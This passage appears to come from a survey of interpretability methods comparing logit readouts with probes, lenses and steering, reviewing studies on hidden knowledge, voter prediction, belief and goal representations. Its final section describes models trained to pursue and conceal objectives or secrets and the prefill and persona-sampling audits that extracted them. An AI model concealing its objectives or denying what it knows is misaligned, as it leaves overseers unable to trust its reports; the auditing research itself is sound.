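In the first row, steering lowers the probability of choosing "2" over "3" from 0.78 to 0.42 or raises it to 0.90. The second row is a check on the method, since that direction should favour "2" by construction. So the pleasure direction influences the choice, but weakly, and small pushes had almost no effect. At layer 13 the effect was reversed. Steering the attention output of layer 14 had the largest effect, shifting the margin by about 2 either way. Without random directions for comparison, we can't tell how much of these shifts is specific to pleasure and how much any large push would cause.

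Removing the direction lowered the margin only from 1.25 to 1.125, and replacing the whole vector with the average for pleasure or pain didn't change it. Bianco and Shiller infer that the information is spread over several components. Their results for single attention heads, the units that make up the attention part, are weak evidence because the largest changes are 0.063, which may be one rounding step. All the margins in those tests are multiples of 0.0625, apparently because the logits were rounded. They also studied only the first 16 of the model's 42 layers, so the layers they call late are in the first half of the network.

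They found that, at layer 15, the strength of the push correlated at 0.94 with the probability of "2" as a share of "2" and "3", but at only 0.20 with the probability of "2" over the whole vocabulary. The push also moved probability to and from other tokens. Anyone measuring steering through logits would therefore have nearly missed the effect by tracking only the full probability of "2". The share captures the effect but leaves out the change in the total probability of the other tokens.

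### The methods side by side

| Method | Access | Training data | What it measures | Causal claim it supports | Main failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logits | Log-probabilities for the answer tokens | None | How strongly the model favours one answer under one prompt | None about the model's internal states | Position, label and wording shift the margin |
| Logit lens | Weights and activations | None | The answer an intermediate vector would give if later layers added nothing | None by itself | Earlier layers use different coordinates |
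| Tuned lens | Weights and activations | Ordinary text, with the model's own predictions as targets | How well an intermediate vector predicts the final answer | None by itself | The learned map uses a feature that only accompanies the answer |
| Probe | Activations | Options with measured utilities | Whether a vector contains enough to predict the preference | None by itself | The probe learns the content of the text, or the test data leak into training |
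| Steering | Activations, with the ability to change them | Whatever produced the direction, such as a probe's data | How the choice changes when a direction is added | Adding this direction is enough to change the choice | A large push creates states that never occur naturally |
| Patching | Activations, with the ability to change them | None, but matched prompts | Whether a vector from one run moves the answer in another | The replaced vector carries something the answer depends on | The two prompts differ in more than the preference |

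## What does it mean when logits and activations disagree?

The logit margin may favour portfolio A while a probe on a middle layer predicts B. This might mean that the activations hold the model's real preference and the output conceals it. Researchers first examined this possibility with factual questions, where they can check whether the output or the probe is right.

### Confident outputs and unsure probes

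Earlier studies had found that probes answer factual questions slightly more accurately than models' outputs, and some compared the mismatch to lying. Liu, Casper and colleagues asked in *Cognitive Dissonance* (2023) whether that comparison was accurate. In their example, a model gives "yes" a high probability when asked whether Sting is a police officer, while a linear probe on its activations picks "no".

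They tested GPT2-XL and GPT-J, two early open models, on questions with two possible answers. BoolQ has yes-or-no questions from web searches, SciQ has science exam questions, and CREAK has true and false claims. To measure a model's output, they compared the probabilities it gave the two answers. To probe its activations, they appended an answer to the question and took the last layer's vector at the final token. They then trained a linear classifier on labelled examples of these vectors to recognise correct answers.

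| Dataset and model | Accuracy of the output | Accuracy of the probe |
|---|---|---|
| BoolQ, GPT2-XL | 61.8% | 62.9% |
| BoolQ, GPT-J | 61.8% | 62.5% |
| SciQ, GPT2-XL | 76.1% | 78.8% |
| SciQ, GPT-J | 84.1% | 88.6% |
| CREAK, GPT2-XL | 51.1% | 63.5% |
| CREAK, GPT-J | 50.4% | 71.0% |

Liu and colleagues distinguish three kinds of disagreement:

- **Confabulation:** the output is confident and wrong, while the probe is unsure.
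- **"Deception":** both are confident, and the probe is right while the output is wrong. The word comes from earlier papers, and here it makes no claim about intent.
- **Heterogeneity:** the output does better on some questions and the probe on others.

On BoolQ and SciQ, the probe and the output rarely contradicted each other with confidence, and when they disagreed, the output was right nearly as often as the probe. Only CREAK produced many cases of "deception", and the probe also made many confident mistakes on that dataset. Combining the two readouts raised GPT-J's accuracy on SciQ to 90.5%, so the output contained information that the probe had missed.

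Much of the probes' advantage came from better calibration. A readout is well calibrated if answers it gives a 70% probability are right about 70% of the time. GPT-J's probes were well calibrated, while its outputs were reasonably calibrated on SciQ and poorly calibrated on the other two datasets. Suppose 100 obscure questions are tested, and the output gives each of its answers a probability of 0.95 but only 45 are right, while the probe gives each of its answers 0.55 and 55 are right. The probe scores ten points higher, but it gives no answer a high probability, so this is poor evidence that the model represented the right answer internally but output a different one.

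A constant bias in the output could produce a similar gap. Suppose the margin of "true" over "false" averages 1.5 for true claims and 0.5 for false ones, with a standard deviation of 0.5 in each group. If every positive margin counts as "true", accuracy is 58%. Moving the cut-off from 0 to 1.0 raises it to 84%. A probe can learn this correction from its labels, but the output is read with a fixed cut-off of zero. Such a bias may explain the near-chance output accuracy on CREAK. Liu and colleagues used a single prompt template in each experiment and think better prompts would probably change the results, especially on CREAK.

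### Hidden knowledge

The claim that a model knows more than it expresses needs a definition of knowledge that applies equally to outputs and activations. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, define it relative to a scoring method $S$. For a question $q$, let $\Omega$ be the set of all pairs of a correct answer $a$ and a plausible incorrect one $\tilde a$. Knowledge is the share of those pairs in which the correct answer scores higher:

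$$K = \frac{1}{|\Omega|}\sum_{(a,\tilde a)\in\Omega} \mathbb{1}\left[S(q,a) > S(q,\tilde a)\right]$$

Here $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. A model has hidden knowledge if some score based on its activations gives a higher average $K$ than every score based on its output probabilities, by more than chance would explain.

The study compared a linear probe with three output scores. The first was the probability of the answer's text after the question, and the second was the same probability adjusted for length. The third, called P(True), came from showing the model a proposed answer and asking whether it was correct. It was the probability of the label for "correct" relative to that of the label for "incorrect".

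In the test, Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B answered about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. The candidates for each question were 1,000 answers sampled from the model, one greedy answer, and the reference answer if it wasn't already among them. Gemma's scores for "Which company is Volvo B58 produced by?" illustrate the measure. The Volvo B58 is a bus, but BMW makes an engine with the same name.

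| Candidate answer | Correct? | Probability of the text | P(True) | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | Yes | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | No | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | No | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| $K$ (8 pairs) | | 3/8 | 5/8 | 8/8 |

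The probe ranks every pair correctly, so its $K$ is perfect even though it isn't confident. It scores "Volvo" only slightly above "BMW Group", and it scores every answer below 0.5.

In all 12 combinations of model and question type, the probe had a higher average $K$ than any of the three output scores. The average relative gap to the best output score was 40%, with 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama. (A rise in $K$ from 0.50 to 0.70 would be a gap of 40%.) P(True) was the best output score every time, and Llama's gap would have been considerably larger without it, so how much knowledge appears hidden depends partly on which output the researcher reads.

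On 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the reference answer above every incorrect candidate even though the model never produced that answer in 1,000 samples. The probe helped less in choosing among answers that the models did produce. Greedy decoding was right on 21.2% of the questions, picking the most probable sampled answer on 22.3%, and picking the sampled answer with the highest probe score on 23.7%.

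### How much of the gap comes from training the probe?

Gekhman and colleagues trained the probe on 2,000 questions, each with one correct and one incorrect answer, and used about 200 more to choose the best layer. They did not fit the output scores to any training data or optimise the prompts used to obtain them.

The constant bias that may explain the result on CREAK can't explain this gap, because adding the same amount to the score of every answer to a question doesn't change their order or $K$. The probe couldn't simply memorise the answers either, because the researchers removed overlapping facts from the training questions. But those questions covered the same four relations as the test, so the probe could learn which of the thousands of entries in the activation vector help to separate right from wrong answers to this kind of question. P(True) can only use whatever direction the model's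 unembedding already gives the two labels.

The definition itself makes the problem sharper. It compares the probe with every possible score based on output probabilities, while the experiment tried three. A trained classifier that reads many log-probabilities would also be an output score. As the earlier algebra showed, the full set of log-probabilities usually determines the final normalised vector $u$. A linear probe on that vector, with weights $\theta$, can then be rewritten as

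$$\theta \cdot u = \sum_i c_i\left[\log P(i) - \log P(0)\right]$$

for some fixed coefficients $c_i$. Ignoring rounding, any knowledge that this probe finds is available from the outputs as well. The probes that Liu and colleagues used read the last layer, so their results partly compare two ways of reading the same kind of vector. One uses two answer tokens before the answer appears, and the other uses trained weights after it.

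A fair comparison would give the logit method and the probe the same labelled questions and the same opportunity for tuning. A simple version fits a regression on the three output scores, chooses the prompt wording on the development questions, and compares the result with the probe. A stronger version trains a classifier on several hundred logits from the same position as the probe's input vector. If the gap remains in both tests, access to labels alone doesn't explain it.

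Fine-tuning the model to answer the questions gives its outputs more of an advantage, because it changes the whole network and not just a readout. Liu and colleagues did this with GPT2-XL. The fine-tuned model's outputs were 6.9% more accurate than the probe on SciQ and 4.0% more accurate on CREAK, where they had been 12 points behind before fine-tuning. The probe stayed 1.7% ahead on BoolQ. These results show that much of an accuracy gap can come from training on labels, but not that the original model could have used the information without fine-tuning.

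How much logits and activations disagree can also depend on the test items. In the grammar study by Wang and colleagues, Gemma-2-9B's average log-probability picked the grammatical sentence from a matched Dutch pair 86% of the time, and the English-trained probe did so 84% of the time. Across the whole set of Dutch sentences, the log-probability had an AUROC of only 0.63, against 0.73 for the probe. Rare words and odd topics lower a sentence's probability, but these effects largely cancel within a matched pair. Comparing logits across unrelated questions can therefore understate how well they separate the options within a single question.

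On plausibility tests, where both sentences were grammatical but one made less sense, log-probability was more accurate than the probe. The two methods measured different properties, so neither was a better overall measure of what the model had learned.

### Predicting how people vote

Most preferences have no right answer that could settle a disagreement between logits and activations. If a researcher trains a probe on the model's own choices, as Gilg and colleagues did, a disagreement is first of all an error by the probe, because those choices are its target. Ball, Allmendinger and colleagues (2026), in *Reading Between the Tokens*, had an outside standard because they used models to predict how people vote. The preferences they studied are those of human voters, and they stress that their results do not imply that models hold preferences.

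Each prompt described an imaginary voter by age, gender, education, income, employment, ideology and views on immigration and inequality, and ended with words such as "I vote for the party". The output forecast used the model's next-token probabilities for the parties.

The activation forecast took more steps. The feed-forward part of a layer adds many fixed vectors to the residual stream, each multiplied by a number that depends on the input. For each party, the researchers trained a probe on political statements from voting-advice websites and selected the fixed vectors most aligned with or opposed to the probe. They kept a vector only if reversing its sign lowered the log-probability of the party's name. They then measured how strongly each voter description activated the remaining vectors and averaged the results over groups of voters.

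For every party, they compared how each forecast divided its support among, say, income groups with how a representative survey did:

$$\Delta = D(\text{output}, \text{survey}) - D(\text{activations}, \text{survey})$$

$D$ is a distance between distributions, so a positive $\Delta$ means the activations did better than the logits. The study covered seven models and elections in the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands and New Zealand.

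Activations outperformed logits most consistently on age, education and employment in the United States and the United Kingdom. They also did well on household income in Canada and on views about immigration and inequality in New Zealand. They were much less successful on demographic traits in New Zealand, political orientation in the Netherlands and immigration in Germany. In most countries, activations outperformed logits more often in instruction-tuned models than in their base versions, which suggests that later training moved the output probabilities away from the survey results.

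Ball and colleagues propose choosing between the output forecast and the activation forecast based on the entropy of the output distribution. They divide the entropy by its maximum, so 1 means support is spread evenly over the groups. Shares of 45%, 35% and 20% give a normalised entropy of 0.95, and shares of 85%, 10% and 5% give 0.47. When the normalised entropy was above 0.85, replacing the output forecast with the activation forecast generally reduced the error. There was less to gain when it was lower.

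This rule needs more testing before anyone relies on it. The regression behind it included only cases where activations outperformed logits, so it estimates how large their advantage will be, not whether they will have one. The explanation is also unsettled. Ball and colleagues suggest that activations help both when output probabilities are too diffuse and when they are too concentrated, but a threshold of 0.85 selects only the diffuse cases.

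Neither forecast was trained on the survey votes, so this comparison is fairer than one with a probe trained on correct answers. But the probes had the parties' positions, which might explain why their forecasts were better. To test this, the researchers added party positions to the prompt, and the output forecast was still worse than the probes' for most parties and models. However, each prompt included only one example per party, far fewer than the probes had for training.

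Another useful check would be to compare the results with a forecast that ignores the model and gives every party the same age and income profile as the whole sample. The imaginary voters matched the survey population, so predictions from activations that barely responded to the descriptions might be close to that profile. Those predictions could then be more accurate than an output that exaggerated the differences between groups, even if the activations contained little information about how those groups vote.

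### Associations behind a refusal

In *What Do Llamas Really Think?*, an early study of preferences in activations, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) looked at cases in which models declined to choose. They asked 13 models which of two words was more positive. They trained a Bradley-Terry probe on the difference between the two words' vectors for harmless pairs of actions, emotions and numbers, then applied it to pairs of countries, religions, political ideologies and careers.

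Mistral 7B refused to compare such groups, but the probe ranked European countries above African ones in 65.6% of pairs and left-wing ideologies above right-wing ones in 59.6%. Further training on a far-right message board reversed the political result for GPT-J, from 71.3% for the left to 55.3% for the right. The probe therefore responds to what a model has learned from its training texts. Safety training seemed to matter less. Across all topics, the average departure from an even split was 7.8 points for the standard WizardVicuna and 8.6 for its uncensored version.

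A refusal doesn't show that the margin between "Europe" and "Africa" is neutral, because their logits can still differ when most of the probability goes to refusing. Tang and colleagues contrasted the probe with the refusals, so we don't know whether the logits of the two words would have agreed with the probe.

The probe also measures an association between a word and "more positive". It learned this association from pairs such as "happy" and "sad", and the model may not use the same association to choose between countries.

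### Four measures of confidence that move apart

Output scores can also disagree with each other. Tran (2026), in *Not One Belief*, tracked four measures of confidence through the same conversations: the confidence the model stated in words, the average probability of the tokens in its answer, P(True), and a linear probe. The probe was trained to predict whether the model's first answer was correct, and was not updated after that.

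Qwen2.5-7B answered 200 trivia questions, 59.5% of them correctly. The user then asked again, agreed, or challenged the answer and offered either a wrong or a correct alternative. The last four columns show the average change in each measure:

| User's next message | Accuracy afterwards | Stated confidence | Token probability | Probe | P(True) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks again | 57.0% | −0.10 | +0.14 | +0.15 | +0.007 |
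| Agrees | 56.5% | −0.10 | +0.14 | +0.15 | +0.002 |
| Offers a wrong answer | 44.5% | −0.17 | +0.02 | −0.03 | −0.258 |
| Offers the correct answer | 84.5% | −0.15 | +0.09 | +0.17 | −0.003 |

When the user only asked again, the probe's score rose by 0.38 on answers that were wrong and stayed wrong. It rose by 0.64 when the model switched to a correct answer the user had supplied. Tran concludes that in this model the probe tracks the answer the model keeps, whether or not it is true. On questions the probe had not seen in training, the rise on persistent errors was 0.32, and no probe trained on shuffled labels showed as large a rise. The pattern was weaker in Llama-3-8B, and in four other models it did not hold on unseen questions.

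Training gave the probe no advantage here. On the first answers, it separated right from wrong with an AUROC of 0.848 on held-out questions, compared with 0.852 for both token probability and P(True). After the user had argued for a wrong answer, the probe fell to 0.649 and token probability to 0.630, while P(True) was 0.862. A researcher who then compared only the probe and P(True) would find the output a better guide to the truth. The probe had only about 200 training questions, which makes it weaker than the one in *Inside-Out*, and the result covers one model and one dataset. Even so, it shows that activations are not always a better guide to the truth than outputs.

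### Finding the cause of a disagreement

If the logits favour portfolio A by 0.4 and a probe predicts B, the easiest explanation to test is that the comparison was unfair because only the probe was trained. To test this, the researcher trains a readout of the logits on the same examples as the probe and applies both to new pairs of portfolios. If they now agree, the original disagreement came from the probe's extra training.

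The answer token may also be a poor measure of the choice. Most of the probability may lie on tokens other than the options, or the model may favour the letter A whichever option it labels. Swapping the labels, adding up the probabilities of each label's spellings and checking how much probability falls outside the options will reveal this. It also helps to ask the question in another form, such as whether B is the better choice, because P(True), the probability a model gives to "True" when asked if an answer is correct, recovered knowledge that the probability of the answer's text missed. If the new margin favours B, the information was available in the output and the first prompt measured it badly.

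Alternatively, the probe may have learned its training task rather than the model's preference. A probe trained on human ratings of portfolios might predict B because people usually like high returns. The shuffled labels and the probe on a separate text encoder described earlier are partial controls. A more direct test keeps the options the same and changes the model's preference, in this example by instructing the model to avoid risk. If the probe reads the preference, its prediction should change with the model's choices. Gilg and colleagues ran this kind of test with tasks instead of portfolios.

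Even if the probe passes, the model may not use the information. If later layers use it, steering along the probe's direction should move the margin towards B, and steering along random directions by the same length should not. Ball and colleagues ran a test of this kind on non-political questions, such as which ice cream an imaginary voter would order. Scaling up the selected vectors raised the logits of party names, while scaling random vectors had no reliable effect. If steering had no effect, that would be evidence that the model doesn't use the information along that direction at that layer, but it may use a different copy.

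Late suppression is a more specific claim, that the model computes a leaning towards B and later layers cancel it. The better performance of probes on middle layers, which Tang and colleagues also found, is weak evidence for this. Late layers prepare the next token, and they may re-encode a preference in a form that a linear probe reads less well without cancelling anything. A lens can show where the margin changes sign, but the researcher also needs to know which layers caused the change. Because each layer adds its result to the residual stream, the final margin splits into a sum of contributions if the scale used in normalisation is held fixed:

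$$z_A - z_B \approx \text{constant} + \sum_\ell (w_A - w_B)\cdot \tilde r_\ell$$

Here $\tilde r_\ell$ is what layer $\ell$ adds, after that fixed scaling. Suppose the constant and the first 30 layers contribute −1.2, which favours B, and the remaining layers contribute +1.6, giving the final margin of 0.4 for A. The researcher can replace the late contributions with those from a similar prompt on which the probe and the logits agree. If the model then chooses B, and the same replacement rarely changes its choice on ordinary prompts, the late layers were suppressing B. The result would not show why, since either training to hide a preference or training to correct an early estimate could produce it.

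## Can logits show what a model believes or what goal it represents?

Suppose a model's logits and a probe both indicate that it favours portfolio A. The model may expect A to do well, or it may give little weight to what happens if A does badly. In decision theory, a choice under uncertainty results from both a belief and a desire, and a logit margin combines the two in one number.

Take a bet that the model can accept or decline. Winning brings a gain $g$, losing costs $l$, and the model gives winning a probability $p$. If the model weighs bets as decision theory prescribes, the margin of "accept" over "decline" is

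$$d = p\,g - (1-p)\,l$$

| | Belief $p$ | Gain $g$ | Loss $l$ | Margin $d$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsure of winning, large gain | 0.5 | 3 | 1 | 1.0 |
| Confident of winning, smaller gain | 0.8 | 1.5 | 1 | 1.0 |

Both models accept with probability 0.73. Measuring the margin more precisely, or averaging it over paraphrases, can't distinguish them, because there is only one equation for three unknowns.

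### Varying the stakes

More equations can. The researcher offers the gain for certain, which gives a margin of $g$, and then the loss for certain, which gives $-l$. Rearranging the first formula gives the belief:

$$p = \frac{d + l}{g + l}$$

For the first model this is (1 + 1)/(3 + 1) = 0.5, and for the second it is (1 + 1)/(1.5 + 1) = 0.8. Doubling every logit or adding a constant bias towards "accept" leaves $p$ unchanged. But the three margins must share a scale. If the second model's margins were twice as large for certain offers as for bets, the formula would give 0.6 instead of 0.8.

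Recovering beliefs from choices goes back to Frank Ramsey's 1926 essay *Truth and Probability*. Ramsey had only choices to work with, so he first needed a scale for desires. He looked for a proposition that a person considers exactly as likely as not. If the person would get one prize if it is true and another if it is false, they don't care whether the prizes are swapped. Swapping the prizes also distinguishes the two models above. If the bet pays when the event doesn't happen, the first model's margin stays at 1.0, while the second's falls to 0.2 × 1.5 − 0.8 × 1, or −0.5.

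Ramsey also required that the person not care about the proposition for its own sake. A related problem arises when the value of the prize depends on the event. Suppose a model gives rain a probability of 0.5 and values an umbrella at 3 if it rains and at 0 otherwise. An umbrella it is sure to get has a margin of 1.5. A bet that gives it an umbrella if it rains and takes away 1 unit of value if it doesn't has a margin of 1.0. The formula then returns a belief in rain of 0.8, because it treats the umbrella's extra value in the rain as extra confidence that it will rain.

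Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, doubt that bets can reveal what a language model believes. A person who chooses to receive a dollar if P is true rather than if Q is true shows that they consider P more likely, because they want the dollar. A model can't receive the dollar, and it isn't clear that it would care about money if it could. They also considered models' behaviour too limited for the method. That objection has weakened now that models act through software tools, but stakes described in a prompt are still only text. The logit margin may change with those stakes because the model has learned how people respond to bets.

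### A belief that fits the choices

If a probability of 0.8 predicts the model's margins on dozens of new bets, the model chooses *as if* it gave the event that probability. Representation theorems, which derive beliefs from choices, prove that numbers fitting the choices exist when the choices are consistent enough, but they don't prove that anything inside the agent stores those numbers.

A model could have an internal estimate of 0.6, for example, that later layers increase to 0.8 when computing whether to accept the bet. It could also have no estimate and accept bets that resemble the ones people accept in its training text. Both models would produce the same margins as one with an internal estimate of 0.8.

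The as-if belief is enough to predict more bets of the same kind, but it may not predict the model's answers when the question changes form. If the model with the internal 0.6 reports its confidence without going through the layers that exaggerate it, it may say 60%, and a researcher could not have predicted this from the betting results.

### One speaker or many?

Language models add an ambiguity that Ramsey didn't face, because they learn to predict text by many different people. A probability of 0.7 for "A" may describe one speaker who leans moderately towards A, with a margin of 0.85. It may also be a forecast that 70% of the people who could have written the prompt would firmly choose A and 30% would firmly choose B. The logits are identical, but only the first case describes a moderate preference. (The second might describe nobody's, and as Gilg and colleagues point out, even a stable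 preference may belong to the persona a model has adopted.)

One way to look for a mixture is to have the model write a sentence about who is speaking before it answers, and to repeat this many times. The probability of "A" should stay near 0.7 after each sentence if there is a single moderate speaker, but with a mixture it should be close to 1 after about 70% of the sentences and close to 0 after the rest. The average should be about 0.7 in both cases, provided that asking for the sentence doesn't itself shift the answers. A split is weaker evidence for a mixture than the lack of one is against it, since the added sentence may create a character that played no part in the original answer.

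Different lines of reasoning can also produce a mixture, without any change of speaker. Kortukov, Komorowski and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Future Behaviors in Reasoning Models Enables Better Steering*, sampled ten responses to each prompt from four open reasoning models and looked for behaviours such as refusing a request or siding with a user who was in the wrong. Depending on the model and the behaviour, between 23% and 88% of prompts led to some responses that showed the behaviour and some that didn't.

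Kortukov and colleagues then cut the responses off after each sentence and let the model finish each fragment ten times. In their example, one response to a request began "Okay, so I need to" and the other "Alright, so I need to". When the model continued from the first sentence of each, it complied in 70% and 40% of the completions, respectively. They infer from this that small changes in wording can have large effects. But with only ten completions each, a gap at least this large would arise about a quarter of the time even if the two openings made no difference. Their broader result, that many prompts leave the model's behaviour open until it reasons, is better supported.

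### The right answer in the top five

Some researchers infer what a model knows from the ranking of its logits. Tao, Wang and colleagues (2024) argue in *Are LLMs Really Not Knowledgeable?* that models often know an answer they fail to give. In their example, a model names Seattle as the capital of Washington state but also gives "Olympia" a high probability. Their measure, Hits@k, is the share of questions for which the correct answer appears among the $k$ highest-ranked tokens. For Llama 3 8B on questions from DBpedia, a database built from Wikipedia, they report a Hits@1 of 17.2% and a Hits@5 of 57.9%.

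Guessing would also score higher when the top five tokens count instead of only the first. Someone who knows that the capital must be a city in Washington, and can name five of them, will usually have Olympia on the list. Similarly, a model could reliably rank the right answer first for 7% of the questions and, for the rest, only narrow the answer down to nine equally plausible candidates, ranked at random.

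$$\text{Hits@1} = 0.07 + 0.93 \times \tfrac{1}{9} \approx 17\%, \qquad \text{Hits@5} = 0.07 + 0.93 \times \tfrac{5}{9} \approx 59\%$$

These figures, for a model that has learned 7% of the answers, almost exactly match the reported ones. Nobody has shown that Llama 3 works this way, but the jump from 17% to 58% is not evidence against it.

The scoring rule makes lucky hits more likely. Tao and colleagues count a token as correct if it shares three consecutive characters with the answer, because many answers are longer than one token. By that rule, "and" is a hit for "Netherlands" and "ing" is a hit for "Washington". This may explain why an entry's fame makes little difference at larger values of $k$. At $k = 100$, Llama 3 8B scores 90.5% on the best-known tenth of the DBpedia entries and 87.1% on the most obscure ones, whereas its full-answer accuracy falls by almost half, from 9.8% to 5.1%.

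The headline figure of 57.9% is also hard to reconcile with the detailed results, because no average of them could be that high. For the same model, dataset and number of tokens, the results are 48.3% for well-known entries, 42.4% for the middle group and 36.9% for obscure ones.

Tao and colleagues defend the measure by noting that the gap appears in every dataset and that it ranks models differently from accuracy, but a lenient scoring rule could produce both patterns. Their second experiment provides better evidence. The prompt allowed the model to answer "unsure", so they removed the tokens for that reply and other uninformative ones, added the best remaining token to the prompt and let the model continue. This raised the accuracy of full answers by 2.5 to 3.8 percentage points for Llama 3 8B on DBpedia and by 6.7 to 11.8 points for the 70B version. The option to say "unsure" therefore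 suppresses some correct answers, though far fewer for the smaller model than a gap of 40 points suggests.

A simple control would show how much of a Hits@5 score reflects knowledge of the particular fact. For each question, the researcher would also score the answer to another question of the same kind, such as the capital of Oregon in place of the capital of Washington. If the right answers reach the top five 58% of the time and the substitutes 50% of the time, knowledge of the particular fact accounts for only a small part of the score. The study of hidden knowledge by Gekhman and colleagues avoided much of this problem by testing whether right answers outrank plausible wrong ones.

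### Four standards for a belief

If neither a consistent set of bets nor a high-ranking token is enough to show what a model believes, another approach is to look inside the model for a representation of truth. Herrmann and Levinstein propose this and give four standards for judging whether a candidate representation works like a belief. A candidate can meet each standard to a greater or lesser degree.

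*Accuracy* means that the representation is mostly right on questions where the model ought to have true beliefs. Otherwise, beliefs couldn't help explain why the model performs well. But many other properties, such as being easy to verify online, coincide with truth on any usable set of questions. In an earlier study, Herrmann and Levinstein re-tested probes that Azaria and Mitchell had trained in 2023 to recognise true statements. The probes' accuracy on a set of common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60% once the test included negated sentences, such as "Paris is not the capital of France".

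*Coherence* means that the representation respects logic and probability and gives the same result for different wordings of one claim. Researchers can test logits for this directly. Suppose a model gives "True" a probability of 0.8 for a statement and 0.5 for its negation. These add up to 1.3, possibly because the model is biased towards the word "True". The margins are 1.39 and 0, and halving their difference corrects for a constant bias, giving 0.67 for the statement and 0.33 for the negation. The corrected probabilities add up to 1 by construction, so testing coherence requires another check, such as whether the model ever gives "P and Q" a higher probability than P. Coherence alone also doesn't show that a representation is the model's own belief, since a representation of what most Westerners believe could be coherent too.

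*Uniformity* means that one decoding method works across subjects. A direction in the activations that tracks truth for the sizes of numbers but not for the locations of cities would not meet this standard. Herrmann and Levinstein cite weak evidence against uniformity from Marks and Tegmark (2023), who found that the truth direction seemed to differ between plain and negated statements about cities. Herrmann and Levinstein also describe the standard as partly practical, because a method that works only where someone has already checked the answers can't reveal anything new.

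*Use* means that the model relies on the representation to produce its output. In one of their hypothetical examples, someone who wants to save money is choosing between record players at $50 and $75, and the model recommends the $50 one. The researcher then shifts the model's representation of "75 is bigger than 50" towards falsehood. If the model now recommends the $75 player, saying it is cheaper, that is evidence of use.

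A logit margin can do well on the first three standards, but showing that the fourth, use, is met also requires intervening on the model's activations. Herrmann and Levinstein accept that language models may have nothing that meets all four standards. They think it would then be much less useful to talk about a model's beliefs.

### Does a model represent where it is heading?

A goal can't be true or false, so accuracy doesn't apply to goals. The nearest substitute is that a target representation, an internal state that encodes the outcome the output is directed towards, should at least predict what the model will do. Kortukov and colleagues tested this on the fragments of reasoning that they had completed ten times each. A linear probe used the activations at the end of each sentence to predict the share of completions that ended in the behaviour.

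The probes correctly predicted whether the behaviour was more likely than not in 64% to 91% of cases, depending on the model and the behaviour. For refusals, sycophancy and following instructions hidden in a text, the predicted probability was typically off by 0.1 to 0.2. Part of this error comes from the labels, each of which is the share of ten completions that showed the behaviour. When the true probability is 0.5, that share is off by 0.12 on average, so even a perfect predictor would appear to make errors of that size.

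A second probe, trained only on activations from final answers, predicted much worse than the first during the reasoning but caught up at the end. So the model's state while it is refusing differs from the state that predicts a refusal ten sentences ahead. Kortukov and colleagues suggest that the predictive state captures the model's intentions, but a state can predict an outcome without representing it as a goal. For example, activations that encode "this request is dangerous" can predict a refusal. The other main comparisons were with random guesses and the dataset average, and neither shows how well a reader could forecast the outcome from the reasoning so far.

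They also used a version of the probe to control behaviour. At each step the model wrote several candidate sentences, and the software kept the one with the highest or lowest predicted probability of the behaviour. In questions about taking a smaller reward sooner, this lowered one model's rate of choosing the short-sighted option from 46% to 5%, or raised it to 89%. The method steers effectively, but it selects text and doesn't change the activations. The result therefore confirms that the probe predicts behaviour well, but doesn't show that the model uses the activations the probe reads.

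Sion (2026), in *Before the Choice*, looked for a representation of the path that a model considers and rejects. Google's Gemma-4-31B read the rules of a small graph in which actions A and B led along separate branches to rewards, and the letter with the higher logit counted as its choice. A probe then used the activation just before the answer to pick the second state along the unchosen branch from six candidates. Each pair of related graphs counted as a success only if the probe was right on both, so guessing would succeed about 2.8% of the time. The probe succeeded on 2.0% of 293 pairs, while a baseline that used a few features of the text and the model's choice succeeded on 19.5%.

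This first null result revealed little about Gemma, because the probe couldn't reliably identify even labels printed in the prompt. An improved probe, which represented each candidate by the model's own activation on reading it, reached 69%. That result was no more informative, because the graph had only two states at that depth and a method that found the chosen state and picked the other reached 82%.

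Sion then built pairs of graphs that differed in which of two continuations on the unchosen branch led to a reward. The activations for the two candidates were identical in both graphs, so a probe could tell them apart only by using the activation before the answer. It was right 52.1% of the time, against 50% for guessing (p = 0.18). The same kind of probe identified the first state on the chosen branch from twelve candidates with 88.6% accuracy and that branch's continuation with 75.6% accuracy, so the method could now detect information about the chosen branch.

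Even this doesn't show that the model lacks a representation of the unchosen path. The 95% interval for accuracy runs from 48.0% to 55.7%, so there may be a small effect, and Sion estimated that a follow-up with 600 new families of graphs would have only about a 35% chance of detecting an effect as small as the one observed. The probe used one simple kind of decoder at one position, so it may have missed information that lies elsewhere or in a form the decoder can't read. When the rules came in a different order, so that the candidates' activations could also differ, accuracy rose to 70.3%. The model may also have compared the branches without keeping track of the states along them, since it needs only the reward gap to choose well, and probes could read the size of that gap from its activations with a score of about 0.93.

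### Models trained to keep a secret

A method is easier to judge when researchers already know the answer because they put it in the model. In a 2025 study, Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue an objective and conceal it, then had auditors try to identify the objective. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025) used a similar audit for three kinds of secret. One model gave hints about a word without ever using it. Another followed an instruction written in a simple code without revealing it. The third gave advice suited to a user of a particular gender but denied knowing the user's gender. The auditor was a smaller language model that was told what kind of secret to look for.

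The third model shows why direct questions are a poor guide to what a model represents. When asked about the user's gender, it responds that it doesn't know. But it is much more accurate than the original model on two-option questions where the right answer depends on the user's gender, so a researcher could find this knowledge by reading the logits on those questions.

The two most successful methods used only the model's inputs and outputs. In one, the researchers wrote the start of the reply, such as "My secret is:", and let the model continue. In the other, they had the model write the user's side of the conversation, where its training in secrecy might not apply. With either method, the auditor found the secret more than 90% of the time when it was the coded instruction or the user's gender, though guessing the gender would succeed half the time. The model's continuations used greedy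 decoding, so in these cases the logits were enough to reveal the secret.

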